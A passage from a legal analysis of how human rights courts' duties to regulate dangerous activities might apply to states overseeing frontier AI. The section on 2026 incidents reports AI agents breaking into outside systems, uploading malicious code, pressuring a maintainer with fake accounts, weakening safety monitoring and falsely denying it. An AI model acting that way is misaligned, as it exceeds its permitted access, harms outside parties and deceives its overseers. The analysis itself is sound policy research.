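Switzerland failed on several of the Court's criteria. Its law required a 20 percent cut in emissions by 2020, although the government's own 2009 assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut 25 to 40 percent. Switzerland missed even the 20 percent target, cutting emissions by about 11 percent on average between 2013 and 2020. Voters rejected a new law in June 2021, and a stopgap law covered only the years to 2024. The Climate Act, which voters approved in 2023, aimed for net zero by 2050 but set intermediate targets only from 2031. When the Court ruled, no law set a target for 2025 to 2030, and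 the government had only promised to propose concrete measures "in good time".

Switzerland also had no carbon budget. The government said there was no established method for calculating one. The judges were not convinced, noting that Germany's Constitutional Court had rejected the same argument and that EU law already provides for indicative budgets. A government could make a similar argument about a budget for AI risk, and its argument would be stronger because no court or parliament has yet shown how to calculate one.

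### Supervision up to December 2026

The Court let Switzerland choose its own remedy under the supervision of the Committee of Ministers, which represents the Council of Europe's member governments. The Committee has been fairly gentle. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2025), the Council of Europe's decision of 17 September, the ministers' deputies strongly welcomed the new Swiss legislation and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice". *Rule 9.2 Communication from NGOs* (2025), by Greenpeace International and others, had argued that this method still produced no carbon budget. The deputies also invited Switzerland to consider creating an independent body to monitor its climate policy.

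On 30 September 2026 the Swiss government told the Committee that it would not set up a climate council. *Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner, 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance to the judgment. The Committee responded on 4 December by keeping the case open. Switzerland must explain how it will reach its 2030 target, which it runs "certain risks" of missing under current plans, and the next review is due by December 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling*). Switzerland must also say how it will monitor its policy without a council, according to *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil* (Anliker, 2026), a statement from the association and Greenpeace Switzerland. The Committee did welcome an outside review that Switzerland had commissioned (Ticinonews, 2026, *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della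 CEDU*).

Two and a half years after the judgment, Switzerland now has a proper climate law and has declined a recommendation without penalty. The Committee can send a state that refuses to comply back to the Court, as it did with Turkey over the imprisoned philanthropist Osman Kavala, but a dispute over an advisory body is much less serious. A government that lost an AI case could expect treatment similar to Switzerland's.

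### The five requirements applied to France

France is a useful example because Mistral AI, which develops general-purpose models, is based there, and because France must comply with both the European Convention and the EU's AI Act.

| What the Court would look for | Nearest equivalent in France | How it would fare |
|---|---|---|
| A quantified overall limit and an end date | None; the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations triggers duties but caps nothing | Fails, if the Court insisted on a figure |
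| Intermediate targets | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026, older models to comply by August 2027 | Weak; these dates say when companies must comply, not how far risk must fall |
| Evidence of progress | Developers' reports to the European Commission on tests and serious incidents | Partly met, but the reports have no target to measure against |
| Up-to-date targets | The Commission can change the threshold and can add models that fall below it | Met on paper |
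| Timely and consistent action | Binding rules, but the first duties on these models came more than four years after the Commission proposed the Act | Arguable |

A court could question France's consistency. Later in the month that France signed the Bletchley Declaration, Reuters reported that France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of large general-purpose models to regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The court would probably give this little weight, because France accepted binding rules a few months later.

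France would probably pass. Switzerland lost because its law had a gap, it had missed an emissions target and it had set no overall limit on emissions, while France has binding rules in force and a regulator that can fine companies. France's weakest point is the AI Act's gap on research and testing before release. Britain would have more difficulty, because the Court wants states to first put their targets into a binding national framework, and testing by Britain's AI Security Institute depends on developers agreeing to it.

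France would have a further defence that Switzerland, which is outside the EU, did not have. In *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the European Court held that it will presume a state has respected the Convention when the state merely carries out its obligations under EU law, unless the protection of rights was manifestly deficient. According to the AI Act's preamble, member states may not restrict the development or sale of AI systems beyond what the Act authorises. France could therefore argue that EU law prevented it from doing more. This would be a good answer to a complaint that the rules on released models are too weak, but a poor answer to a complaint about research or national security, which the Act largely does not regulate.

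### What could replace a carbon budget?

Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted, so a limit of 1.5 degrees corresponds to a fixed carbon budget. The IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit another 400 billion tonnes and have a 67 percent chance of staying within the limit. Switzerland has about 0.11 percent of the world's population, so an equal share per person gives it 0.44 billion tonnes. The association used this figure and calculated that Switzerland would exhaust its budget by about 2034 even with its planned cuts.

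The most obvious AI counterpart to carbon emissions is the amount of computation used in training. Legislation already uses this measure, and officials can check it against a company's records. But it cannot be meaningfully added up across models or countries. Nobody has shown that ten models trained with 10²⁵ calculations each are as dangerous as one trained with 10²⁶, so governments could not share out a world total as they can with carbon.

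The relation between computation and ability is also changing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. He said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Those models would fall below the threshold in California's law. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, but further progress in algorithms would weaken it too.

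OpenAI's Altman and Brockman had suggested a different kind of limit a few days earlier. According to The Next Web, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each successive limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested setting the limits by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Their scheme has no total to use up, so it is closer to the Court's intermediate targets than to a carbon budget.

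Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he criticised the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful results. This can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A judge would notice that OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors and that any measure will suit some companies' methods better than others'. But Kaplan's objections are technical, and an independent expert could test them.

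Neither yardstick has the legal backing of the 1.5 degree limit. Governments had accepted that limit in the climate negotiations, and Switzerland had built its national policy on it, before the Court relied on it. A proposal from two company executives has no such backing, however sensible it is. If France and other states adopted a capability limit in a treaty or in their own laws, the legal position would change quickly, because the Court gives weight to whether a state has broken its own rules.

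A pass-or-fail test might work better than a running total. For example, a government could prohibit the release of any model that, in careful trials, enabled untrained people to complete the main steps in making a biological weapon. The EU's code of practice already asks developers to define levels of dangerous capability and say what risk they would accept, but it lets each company set its own thresholds. France could ask the Commission to set them instead. Since the Committee of Ministers accepted a method that Switzerland chose itself, a court that required some form of quantification would probably accept a fairly crude one, as long as the government had committed itself to it.

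### Is the reasoning only about climate change?

The text of *KlimaSeniorinnen* strongly supports the view that the judgment is limited to climate change. The judges called the issues unprecedented and spent nine paragraphs on how climate change differs from other environmental cases. There is no single source of harm, carbon dioxide is not poisonous at ordinary concentrations, and the remedy requires changes throughout the economy. They said they were developing an approach tailored to those features. A year later, in *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court declined to extend the climate rules on associations to a case about toxic waste. If judges would not apply those rules to another form of pollution, they might well be reluctant to apply the rest of the judgment to AI.

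The Court also relied on a goal that states had agreed on and on large-scale deaths, neither of which exists yet for AI. Anliker's statement refers to more than 50,000 heat deaths in European cities in the summer of 2026 alone.

The argument for a wider reading is that the Court adapted its rules because the old ones did not suit a danger to everybody at once, and climate change is not the only such danger. The Court described the Convention as a living instrument that judges must interpret in light of present-day conditions. Its concern that short-term interests would defeat long-term ones applies at least as well to companies and countries racing to build more powerful AI. The framework duty is also much older than climate litigation, and Évelyne Schmid and Véronique Boillet, who intervened in the case as law professors at Lausanne, had told the Court that this duty covers dangers with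 no specific source.

The wider reading is more convincing for the rules on causation and shared responsibility, which come from general law, and there is no good reason to confine them to the climate. It is less convincing for the narrow margin of appreciation on aims, which depends on commitments that states have not made about AI, and for the requirement of a quantified budget, which depends on a physical relationship between emissions and warming that has no equivalent in AI.

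Governments might also be worse off if they persuaded a court that the climate method does not apply to AI. The Court said it departed from its earlier cases because they concern identifiable sources of harm, where the state can act at the source. A handful of companies training models in known data centres fit that description better than millions of cars and boilers do. Without the climate method, a claimant would fall back on the *Öneryıldız* rule, which does not require a budget, though it would still be hard to identify the victims.

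## What must a state find out, disclose and investigate?

Judges who would not tell a government how to regulate AI might still rule that the government had failed to assess the danger, to tell people about it, or to investigate when something went wrong. These three obligations make up the procedural duty. They are easier for a court to enforce, because a judge can check whether an assessment exists without deciding which experts are right, and a government that loses can comply without giving up its policy. But a government can study a danger carefully, publish what it finds and then do very little about it.

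The leading European cases on assessment and information were decided under the right to private and family life. They are still relevant to the right to life because the Court's principles under the two rights are largely the same, as it confirmed in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

### Assessing the danger first

In 2016 Norway granted companies ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Two environmental groups and six young people objected that nobody had first assessed how burning the fuel would affect the climate. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights set out what a state must do before it authorises a potentially dangerous activity of this kind. The state must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive assessment in good faith, using the best available science. For oil and gas, the assessment must estimate the project's greenhouse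 gas emissions, including those from fuel burned abroad. The state must also check whether the project is compatible with its climate obligations and consult the public while "all options are still open".

The Court acknowledged that Norway's process did not meet this standard in 2016, but it found no breach because officials could still make the full assessment, and refuse permission, before any extraction began. Norwegian law has three stages: opening an area, licensing exploration and approving extraction. An exploration licence gives a company no right to extract. The Court knew that the ministry had apparently approved several extraction projects without assessing the emissions from burning the fuel. It warned that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the duty, but it relied on recent court rulings and the government's assurance that officials would make these assessments in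 future.

Heri and Jamali (2025) object in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the ruling encourages governments to "fix it later", because by the last stage companies have found the oil and are ready to extract it. This is a good objection, particularly since a campaign group had told the Court that the omissions continued after Norway's Supreme Court ruled on the issue in 2020.

A government could defend its AI policy in the same way, by saying that training a model commits nobody to releasing it, so an assessment just before release is early enough. This argument is reasonable for misuse by customers, provided nobody steals the model first, but it is poor for loss of control. Exploring for oil does little harm to the climate by itself, whereas AI models broke into real computer systems in 2026 while developers were still testing them. The last moment when all options are open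 therefore comes before a developer gives a powerful model access to the internet, a stage that the EU's AI Act largely leaves out.

The Court did not object that, in Norway, the oil company writes the assessment at the extraction stage. Officials then decide whether to approve the project. AI developers also assess their own models, but in Europe and the United States no official has to approve the result before release.

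### Telling the people at risk

*Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998), a European Court of Human Rights case, concerned forty women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory in Manfredonia, in southern Italy. An explosion there in 1976 put 150 people in hospital with acute arsenic poisoning. A 1988 decree required the mayor and the prefect, the central government's local representative, to tell residents about the hazards and what to do in an accident. The prefect sent an emergency plan to the civil defence authorities, but residents had still received no information when the factory stopped making fertiliser in 1994. The Court held unanimously that Italy had breached the women's right to private and family life by failing to give them information they needed to judge the risk of staying.

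The women had first relied on freedom of expression, which includes a freedom to receive information. The Court held that this does not require a state to collect and publish information of its own accord. The state therefore owes the duty in *Guerra* to the people the danger affects, and a journalist who wanted to know what governments had learned about AI models could not rely on it.

A case brought by North Sea oilfield divers extended the duty. Divers who return to normal pressure too quickly can develop decompression sickness, so diving companies follow tables that say how slowly to bring them up. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), Norway's Petroleum Directorate compared the tables in 1984 and found that the fastest and slowest differed by almost a week for a dive to 1,000 feet. The Directorate called this "disturbing" but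 did not warn the divers. The companies kept their tables secret because faster ones helped them win contracts. The Directorate could demand a table before a dive, but a Norwegian court noted that its staff had not reviewed the tables because they did not understand them. Decompression sickness became extremely rare once the companies adopted standard tables in 1990.

Seven disabled divers brought the case. The European Court found nothing wrong with Norway's regulations, inspections or test dives, but it found a breach because the state had neither made the companies disclose their decompression tables nor shared its own concerns. Experts at the time disagreed about the long-term effects of decompression sickness, and the Court treated this as a reason for the state to be more cautious and more open. As Strasbourg Observers noted, the ruling also means that a state may have to disclose information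 nobody has requested. In *Greenpeace Nordic*, the Court added that the right does not depend on whether the danger materialises. It examined the complaint even though the companies had already given up all ten licences.

An AI developer's test results resemble the diving tables in that the company holds them, competition gives it a reason to keep bad ones quiet, and a regulator may lack the staff to understand them. But a diver can refuse a job and a family can leave Manfredonia, while someone who learns that a model could help to make a virus can do almost nothing about it personally. A claimant in an AI case would therefore do better to rely on the second purpose the Court gives the duty, which is to make officials weigh the competing interests properly.

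A government can meet its duty to inform people about a risk and still fail to protect them from it. In *Locascia and Others v. Italy* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Italy had let pollution keep endangering residents' health but had told them enough about the risk.

### When a near miss requires an investigation

After the explosion at the Ümraniye rubbish tip, Turkish courts convicted two mayors of neglecting their duties, but not of causing deaths, and suspended their fines of less than ten euros each. The European Court of Human Rights found that this response was a second breach of the right to life, in addition to the failure to prevent the explosion. After an unintentional death, a state can often meet its duty by letting the family sue for compensation. But it may have to prosecute if officials understood the likely consequences of a dangerous activity and did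 not use their powers to avert them. Two dissenting judges accused the majority of acting like a further court of appeal.

According to an extract in *Oneryildiz v Turkey*, a digest of the judgment, an official inquiry is required after an industrial disaster mainly because public authorities are "often the only entities to have sufficient relevant knowledge" of how it happened. After an AI disaster, however, most of that knowledge would be in a company's records, possibly in another country. A state could hardly investigate properly unless its law let officials obtain those records quickly.

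Nobody has died in the AI incidents so far, so a state's duty to investigate them depends on when a near miss is enough to trigger it. Paragraph 27 of the Human Rights Committee's General comment 36 requires a state to investigate an incident that killed nobody if "potentially lethal force" created a serious risk of death. The Committee evidently had shootings in mind. Breaking into a computer is not force in any ordinary sense, though someone could argue that an attack on a hospital's life-support machines is lethal force.

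The European test of real and imminent risk is wider because it does not require force, but the cases still involve danger to particular people. In its guide to the right to life, the European Court of Human Rights gives the example of a man who threatened to kill someone while trying to break down that person's door with an axe. A politician who complained that a newspaper article had put his life at risk did not persuade the Court that the threat was serious enough.

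### Did the 2026 incidents put lives at risk?

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it was an internal agent without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models, and it had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at the agency that runs Medicare noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

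The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything. It was therefore a serious security breach, but it did not put anyone's life at risk in the legal sense.

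Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic said in its September assessment that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed that their models also entered companies' systems during tests.

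In a July test by Britain's AI Security Institute, the same Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model was no less likely to attack.

The two cases of malicious code came closest to endangering life, because programmers build other software out of public packages and some of that software may run in hospitals or power stations. But a claimant would have to show that the code was about to reach such a system, and no public evidence suggests that it was. Probably none of these incidents obliged a state to investigate under the right to life.

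Governments and companies looked into them anyway. Australia set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review by its agencies and began a forensic investigation, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026). The public learned most of the details in November, when a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. Anthropic and the British institute each published a study of what had gone wrong in its own tests.

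If someone had died, these inquiries would probably not have been enough. The Committee requires investigations to be independent, but the British institute was studying its own test, which it had run with internet access on and the model's safeguards against hacking off. Because the institute is part of the government, Britain could not have blamed such a death solely on a private company. The Australian review also involved agencies reviewing the government's own handling of OpenAI's warning.

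The incidents may matter more as evidence of what governments know. Detailed public reports of models breaking out of tests would serve as evidence in an AI case, as published research on asbestos did in *Brincat*, and a government that had read them would have little excuse for not assessing the danger.

### Which incidents companies have to report

A government can investigate an incident only if it learns about it. The EU and California both require developers to report certain incidents, but most of these requirements apply only after harm has happened.

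| | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Main triggers | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury from loss of control or from unauthorised access to a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
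| Deadline | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, and 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The European Commission and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries |
| Would it cover the Medicare breach? | Doubtful, since an internal agent did the damage outside the EU | No, since nobody was hurt and the agent did not deceive OpenAI |

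California's rule on deception comes closest to a requirement to report near misses. In October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring, and one agent had falsely denied doing so. A developer must report such behaviour only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, so the state may never hear about a case the developer considers minor.

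Other industries report more. EU law gives pilots and airline staff 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety, whether or not anyone was hurt. A similar rule for AI could cover any case in which a model enters an outside system without authorisation. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, and the Medicare case is an obvious reason to include such a rule.

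A court is unlikely to insist on a particular reporting deadline, since states may choose their means. But it could ask how a government can keep its risk assessment up to date if it learns of near misses only when companies choose to disclose them. The duty to assess risk set out in *Kurt* would support that question if the Court extended it beyond domestic violence.

### Trade secrets and national security

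Companies and governments have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A description of how an agent entered a server can help the next attacker, and detailed results from tests on biological weapons might show people which instructions work.

The European Court has given commercial secrecy little weight where people's health is at risk. In *Vilnes* it criticised Norway for letting diving companies treat their decompression tables as business secrets, and said the authorities should have ensured full transparency. In *Guerra*, Italian law forbade officials from disclosing industrial secrets they learned from a chemical factory's safety reports, but the Court still ruled against Italy. Since 1995, Italian law had required companies to complete an information sheet that the ban did not cover. AI law could similarly require developers to publish which dangerous abilities they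 tested for, how the model performed and what safeguards they added, without making them publish the test questions or the model's answers.

Governments may withhold more information on national security grounds, but they cannot simply refuse to disclose it. In *McGinley and Egan*, the Christmas Island veterans' case, the Court said that a state engaged in hazardous activities with hidden effects on health must provide an "effective and accessible procedure" for seeking the relevant information. Britain won because the veterans could have asked a pensions tribunal to order disclosure. It lost *Roche v. the United Kingdom* in 2005 because a former soldier who had taken part in mustard and nerve gas tests had no adequate way to obtain his records.

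The same compromise applies to investigations. European case law does not oblige a state to publish every investigative file. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), about a secret CIA prison, the Court accepted that a state may need to withhold some material, but required it to disclose as much as possible and to compensate for the disadvantage to the other side. The Human Rights Committee uses stricter wording in paragraph 28 of its general comment, under which states should publish the steps, findings and recommendations of an investigation, with only "absolutely necessary" redactions.

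The US administration's secrecy about AI testing is difficult to defend by the standard of these cases. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework that gives officials early access to the most capable models. The European cases do not bind the United States, and paragraph 28 concerns investigations of possible violations, not routine tests. But general comment 36 says that states should give the public appropriate access to information on environmental hazards, so the Committee could ask at its next review of the United States why AI hazards are different. Officials could fairly answer that individual test results are sensitive. That is a much weaker reason to withhold the framework's rules, because knowing which agency tests a model, and what happens if it fails, would hardly help an attacker.

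## Do the Inter-American and African systems demand more?

The Inter-American and African systems demand more on paper. Their judges and experts have required precaution to protect life, let campaign groups bring cases for whole communities, and told governments which laws to change. The European Court has been more cautious on all three. But almost none of the companies that build frontier models work from a country that the Inter-American or African system can rule against.

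### From a massacre to a fireworks factory

On 14 January 1990 about 60 paramilitaries drove into Pueblo Bello, a village in northern Colombia, with a list of names. They abducted, tortured and killed 43 men. In *Pueblo Bello Massacre v. Colombia* (2006), the Inter-American Court of Human Rights quoted *Osman* and adopted its own version of the test. A state must protect people from private violence if it is aware of "real and imminent danger for a specific individual or group of individuals" and has a reasonable possibility of preventing it. The Court's later wording also covers danger the authorities should have known about.

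The families won although nobody proved that officials knew when or how the attack would happen. The complaint about prevention in the Moscow theatre case had failed for lack of similar proof. Colombia was in a worse position than Russia because it had helped to create the danger. For years its law had encouraged civilians to form armed self-defence groups, which then turned to crime, and the Court held that this strengthened the state's duty to protect people wherever the groups operated. A claimant could try this argument against a government that had subsidised an AI developer, but it would be weaker because AI companies operate lawfully, whereas Colombia had declared the groups illegal and then failed to dismantle them.

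The leading case on dangerous industry at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights did not depend on that test. On 11 December 1998 a private fireworks factory exploded in Santo Antônio de Jesus, in north-eastern Brazil, killing 60 people, 59 of them women and girls. Some children had started working there at age six. According to the Court, the army had registered the factory in 1995 and authorised it to store 20,000 kilograms of potassium nitrate and 2,500 kilograms of black powder. There was no record of any inspection before the explosion, although a court had convicted one of the owners over an earlier explosion in 1996. Brazil had accepted the Court's jurisdiction one day before the disaster.

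In its 2020 judgment the Court held that states must "regulate, supervise and monitor" dangerous activities that pose significant risks to life, citing *Öneryıldız* in support. Brazil had regulated fireworks manufacture by classing it as hazardous and requiring a licence, but it had failed to supervise and monitor the factory. The authorities had licensed the factory, so they knew what went on there and had to supervise it. The Court said that supervision of such work should be "the highest possible". Brazil answered that it could not check every business in so large a country. In reply to a separate claim about working conditions, it also argued that nobody had proved a real and immediate danger. In finding a breach of the right to life, the judges asked whether Brazil had inspected the factory and whether its failure to do so had contributed to the explosion, but not whether the danger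 was immediate.

The result resembles *Kotilainen*, where Finland had a sound gun law and did not use it. The Inter-American standard is stricter, though, because the Court rarely relies on a margin of appreciation. If a country required AI developers to register, its government could not plead ignorance of what they did. With only a handful of companies to inspect, it would also struggle to argue, as Brazil did, that there were too many businesses. A claimant would have more trouble showing that AI is "dangerous". Brazilian law already classed fireworks as hazardous, but if a government had never classed AI that way, the claimant would have to prove it.

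### Precaution in the Americas

In *Inhabitants of La Oroya v. Peru*, decided in November 2023 and notified in March 2024, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to keep activities within its jurisdiction from causing significant environmental harm, and that its diligence must be proportionate to the risk. The case concerned a smelter in the Peruvian Andes that opened in 1922 and later belonged to the state, which sold it to a subsidiary of an American group in 1997. Studies found dangerous levels of lead in the blood of almost all the young children tested.

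The 80 residents who won had to show that the pollution was a significant risk to health, that they had been exposed to it, and that Peru had failed to prevent it, but not that the smelter had caused each illness. The Court found that Peru had breached the right to life of two residents who had died, as well as the rights to health and a healthy environment. The European Court took a similar view of causation in *Cannavacciuolo* a year later, so the two systems are now close on this point. Both cases concerned poisons whose effects scientists understood.

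The Inter-American Court goes furthest in its advisory opinions, which answer general questions from states and do not find anyone in breach. Colombia requested Advisory Opinion 23 (2017) out of concern about damage to the Caribbean Sea. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inter-American Court establishes historic precedent for the protection of human rights*, states must avoid causing significant environmental damage inside or outside their territory, and must regulate, supervise and monitor activities that could cause it. They must also require an impact assessment beforehand and have a contingency plan. The Court extended the protection to some people abroad.

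The same opinion contains the clearest statement of precaution from any human rights court. To protect life and personal integrity, states must follow the precautionary principle where there are "plausible indications" that an activity could cause serious or irreversible damage to the environment, even without scientific certainty. This is firmer than the European Court's wording in *Tătar*. Plausible indications are much easier to show than a real and immediate risk, and the published research on AI misuse would probably be enough if the rule applied to such misuse.

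Chile and Colombia then asked about climate change. In the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Advisory Opinion AO-32/25* (2025), the judges declared a climate emergency because of the urgency of action, the severity of the effects and the complexity of the response. They held that states must therefore act with "enhanced due diligence". This includes:

- assessing the risks in depth and keeping the assessment up to date;
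- taking ambitious preventive measures against the worst climate scenarios;
- using the best available science;
- continuously monitoring whether the measures work;
- regulating and supervising the due diligence that companies carry out;
- giving the public information, a say in decisions and access to courts;
- cooperating more closely with other states.

States must also set binding targets for cutting emissions. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Advisory Opinion AO-32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) stresses the duty to control private actors that significantly affect the climate, including energy and financial companies. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already called for "stringent" due diligence on greenhouse gases in 2024, so the opinion is less novel than Celorio (2025) suggests in *Advisory Opinion 32/25 on the Climate Emergency and Human Rights*,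 which credits the Court with making history.

The list of steps would suit AI almost without changes. It requires more than *KlimaSeniorinnen* does with regard to companies, and a government could follow most of it without a carbon budget. The reasons for the higher standard fit less well, because the Court relied on a body of climate science that governments had accepted, although one could argue that AI risk is also urgent, severe and complex.

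### Oil, toxic waste and the African Charter

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the expert body that monitors the African Charter, published its General Comment 3 on the right to life in 2015. In it, the Commission interprets the right as covering a dignified life and asks states to take preventive steps to protect the environment and to respond to epidemics and other emergencies. A state is responsible for killings by private actors if it fails to exercise due diligence to prevent them. States must also hold companies accountable when they cause or contribute to arbitrary deaths.

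The general comment requires a machine with any autonomy in selecting human targets or using force to remain under "meaningful human control". This is more definite than the Human Rights Committee's paragraph on autonomous weapons, but it covers only weapons. In a non-binding resolution in 2021, the Commission also asked states to work towards comprehensive legal and ethical rules for AI.

The Commission's best-known decision on industry is *SERAC v. Nigeria* (2001). Two campaign groups complained after a consortium of Nigeria's state oil company and Shell contaminated soil and water in Ogoniland and soldiers attacked villages whose residents had protested. The Commission found breaches of several rights, including the right to life and the right of peoples to a satisfactory environment. Under the environmental right, it held that a state must take reasonable measures to prevent pollution.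 The state must also order or at least permit independent scientific monitoring, require and publish impact studies before any major industrial development, and give information to communities exposed to hazardous materials.

An equivalent rule for AI would require independent access to a model and a published study before a large training run, which is more than the EU or California demands. But the finding on the right to life concerned Ogoniland, where soldiers had killed people and the state was a partner in the oil business. It therefore gives little guidance on how far a government must go in regulating a private company whose product has harmed nobody.

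In 2023 the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights dealt with a case about a foreign company's conduct. On 19 August 2006 the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by the oil trader Trafigura, reached Abidjan carrying 528 cubic metres of toxic waste, according to the Court's *Résumé de l'arrêt*. A local contractor dumped it around the city. Seventeen people died and many thousands sought medical help. The government settled with Trafigura the next year and gave up its legal claims. Amnesty International's *Protecting the environment and people's right to health against actions by corporates* (2024) reports that only a handful of families received compensation and that no criminal court held a state official accountable.

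In *LIDHO and Others v. Republic of Côte d'Ivoire* (2023), three human rights groups sued Côte d'Ivoire over toxic waste dumped in Abidjan in 2006. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights found breaches of the rights to life, health, information, an effective remedy and a satisfactory environment. It accepted that multinational companies also have responsibilities under international law, but held that the state had to prevent the waste from entering the country and deal with the consequences. It ordered a compensation fund, a new investigation, medical care for victims and reforms that would let courts hold companies liable.

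In his dissenting opinion, Judge Blaise Tchikaya (2023) argued that the majority had not properly established the state's liability and that the damage was attributable to Trafigura. A government would make the same argument after an AI disaster, but under this judgment the company's fault would not excuse the state's own omissions. However, the judges did not have to work out what prevention required, because a treaty already prohibited importing hazardous waste into Africa, and no treaty specifies which AI models a government must keep out.

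The African Court has not yet ruled on climate change, but the Pan African Lawyers Union asked it for an advisory opinion on 2 May 2025. According to allAfrica's *Le continent a-t-i un droit aux réparations climatiques ?* (2026), about 117 organisations and states have made submissions, the opinion should arrive in 2027, and the Court is considering public hearings in each region of the continent. Dozens of the submissions concentrate on reparations, which matter greatly for droughts and floods but much less for a catastrophe that might leave nobody able to pay or collect them. In May 2026 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights invited contributions to a general comment on the right to the environment (*Call for submissions of substantive input*, 2026), which may be more useful on prevention.

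### The three systems compared

| | European | Inter-American | African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Real and immediate risk for the operational duty; general knowledge is enough for dangerous activities | Much the same split, with the "highest possible" supervision for very hazardous work | Due diligence, with no settled test of immediacy |
| Precaution | Applied to the right to life in *Cannavacciuolo*, to a proven hazard | Required on "plausible indications" of serious or irreversible environmental damage | No general rule, but impact studies before major industrial projects |
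| Corporate duties | States must regulate companies | States must also supervise companies' own due diligence | States must hold companies to account; the Court says companies have responsibilities too |
| Collective claims | Associations may sue over climate change, but not over toxic waste | Groups may petition the Commission for others, and the Court can add victims in mass cases | Groups may complain without being victims |
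| Remedies | Mainly compensation, with some general measures; governments supervise | Detailed orders on laws, inspections, clean-up and health care; the Court supervises | Funds, investigations and law reform; states often fail to comply |

The largest practical differences are in the last two rows. In the fireworks case, Brazil objected that some victims were missing from the original list, but the Inter-American Court added them because its rules allow this after large-scale violations. It also ordered Brazil to overhaul safety policy at fireworks plants, as Teixeira (2020) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation. A court that issues such detailed orders could require a government to inspect AI developers regularly, whereas the European Court would more often let the government choose its own measures. Such orders are not always effective. The African Court has reported that states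 fully carry out only a small minority of its judgments.

### Which rules would carry over to AI developers

The duty to regulate, supervise and inspect dangerous activities would apply most easily to AI. The Inter-American Court derived it from the rights to life and personal integrity and first developed it for hospitals and blood banks, so it has never depended on the environment. The duty to control a danger that the state helped to create and General Comment 3's duty of due diligence both come from the right to life alone.

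Precaution is harder to classify. Advisory Opinion 23 requires it to protect human life, but only where the activity threatens the environment. An epidemic that began when someone followed an AI model's instructions would not be environmental damage in the ordinary sense. A claimant could reply that people should be protected from a danger that reaches them directly at least as well as from one that reaches them through a river. This argument is persuasive, but no court has accepted it, and the Inter-American Court took the precautionary principle from environmental treaties that have no counterpart for AI.

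The Nigerian rules on monitoring and impact studies rest on Article 24 of the African Charter, which gives peoples a right to a satisfactory environment. They would apply to AI only by analogy. Enhanced due diligence rests on a mixture of sources, including a right to a healthy climate that the Inter-American Court inferred from the right to a healthy environment. The American Convention does not mention the environment, and the Court found the right to a healthy environment in a general article on economic, social and cultural rights.

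By a narrow majority, the Inter-American judges also declared in 2025 that international law absolutely prohibits human conduct that could irreversibly damage the vital balance of the ecosystem on which life depends. This prohibition does not clearly extend to human extinction caused by AI, because it concerns ecosystems, and an AI system could in theory kill everyone without damaging one.

### How far the two systems reach

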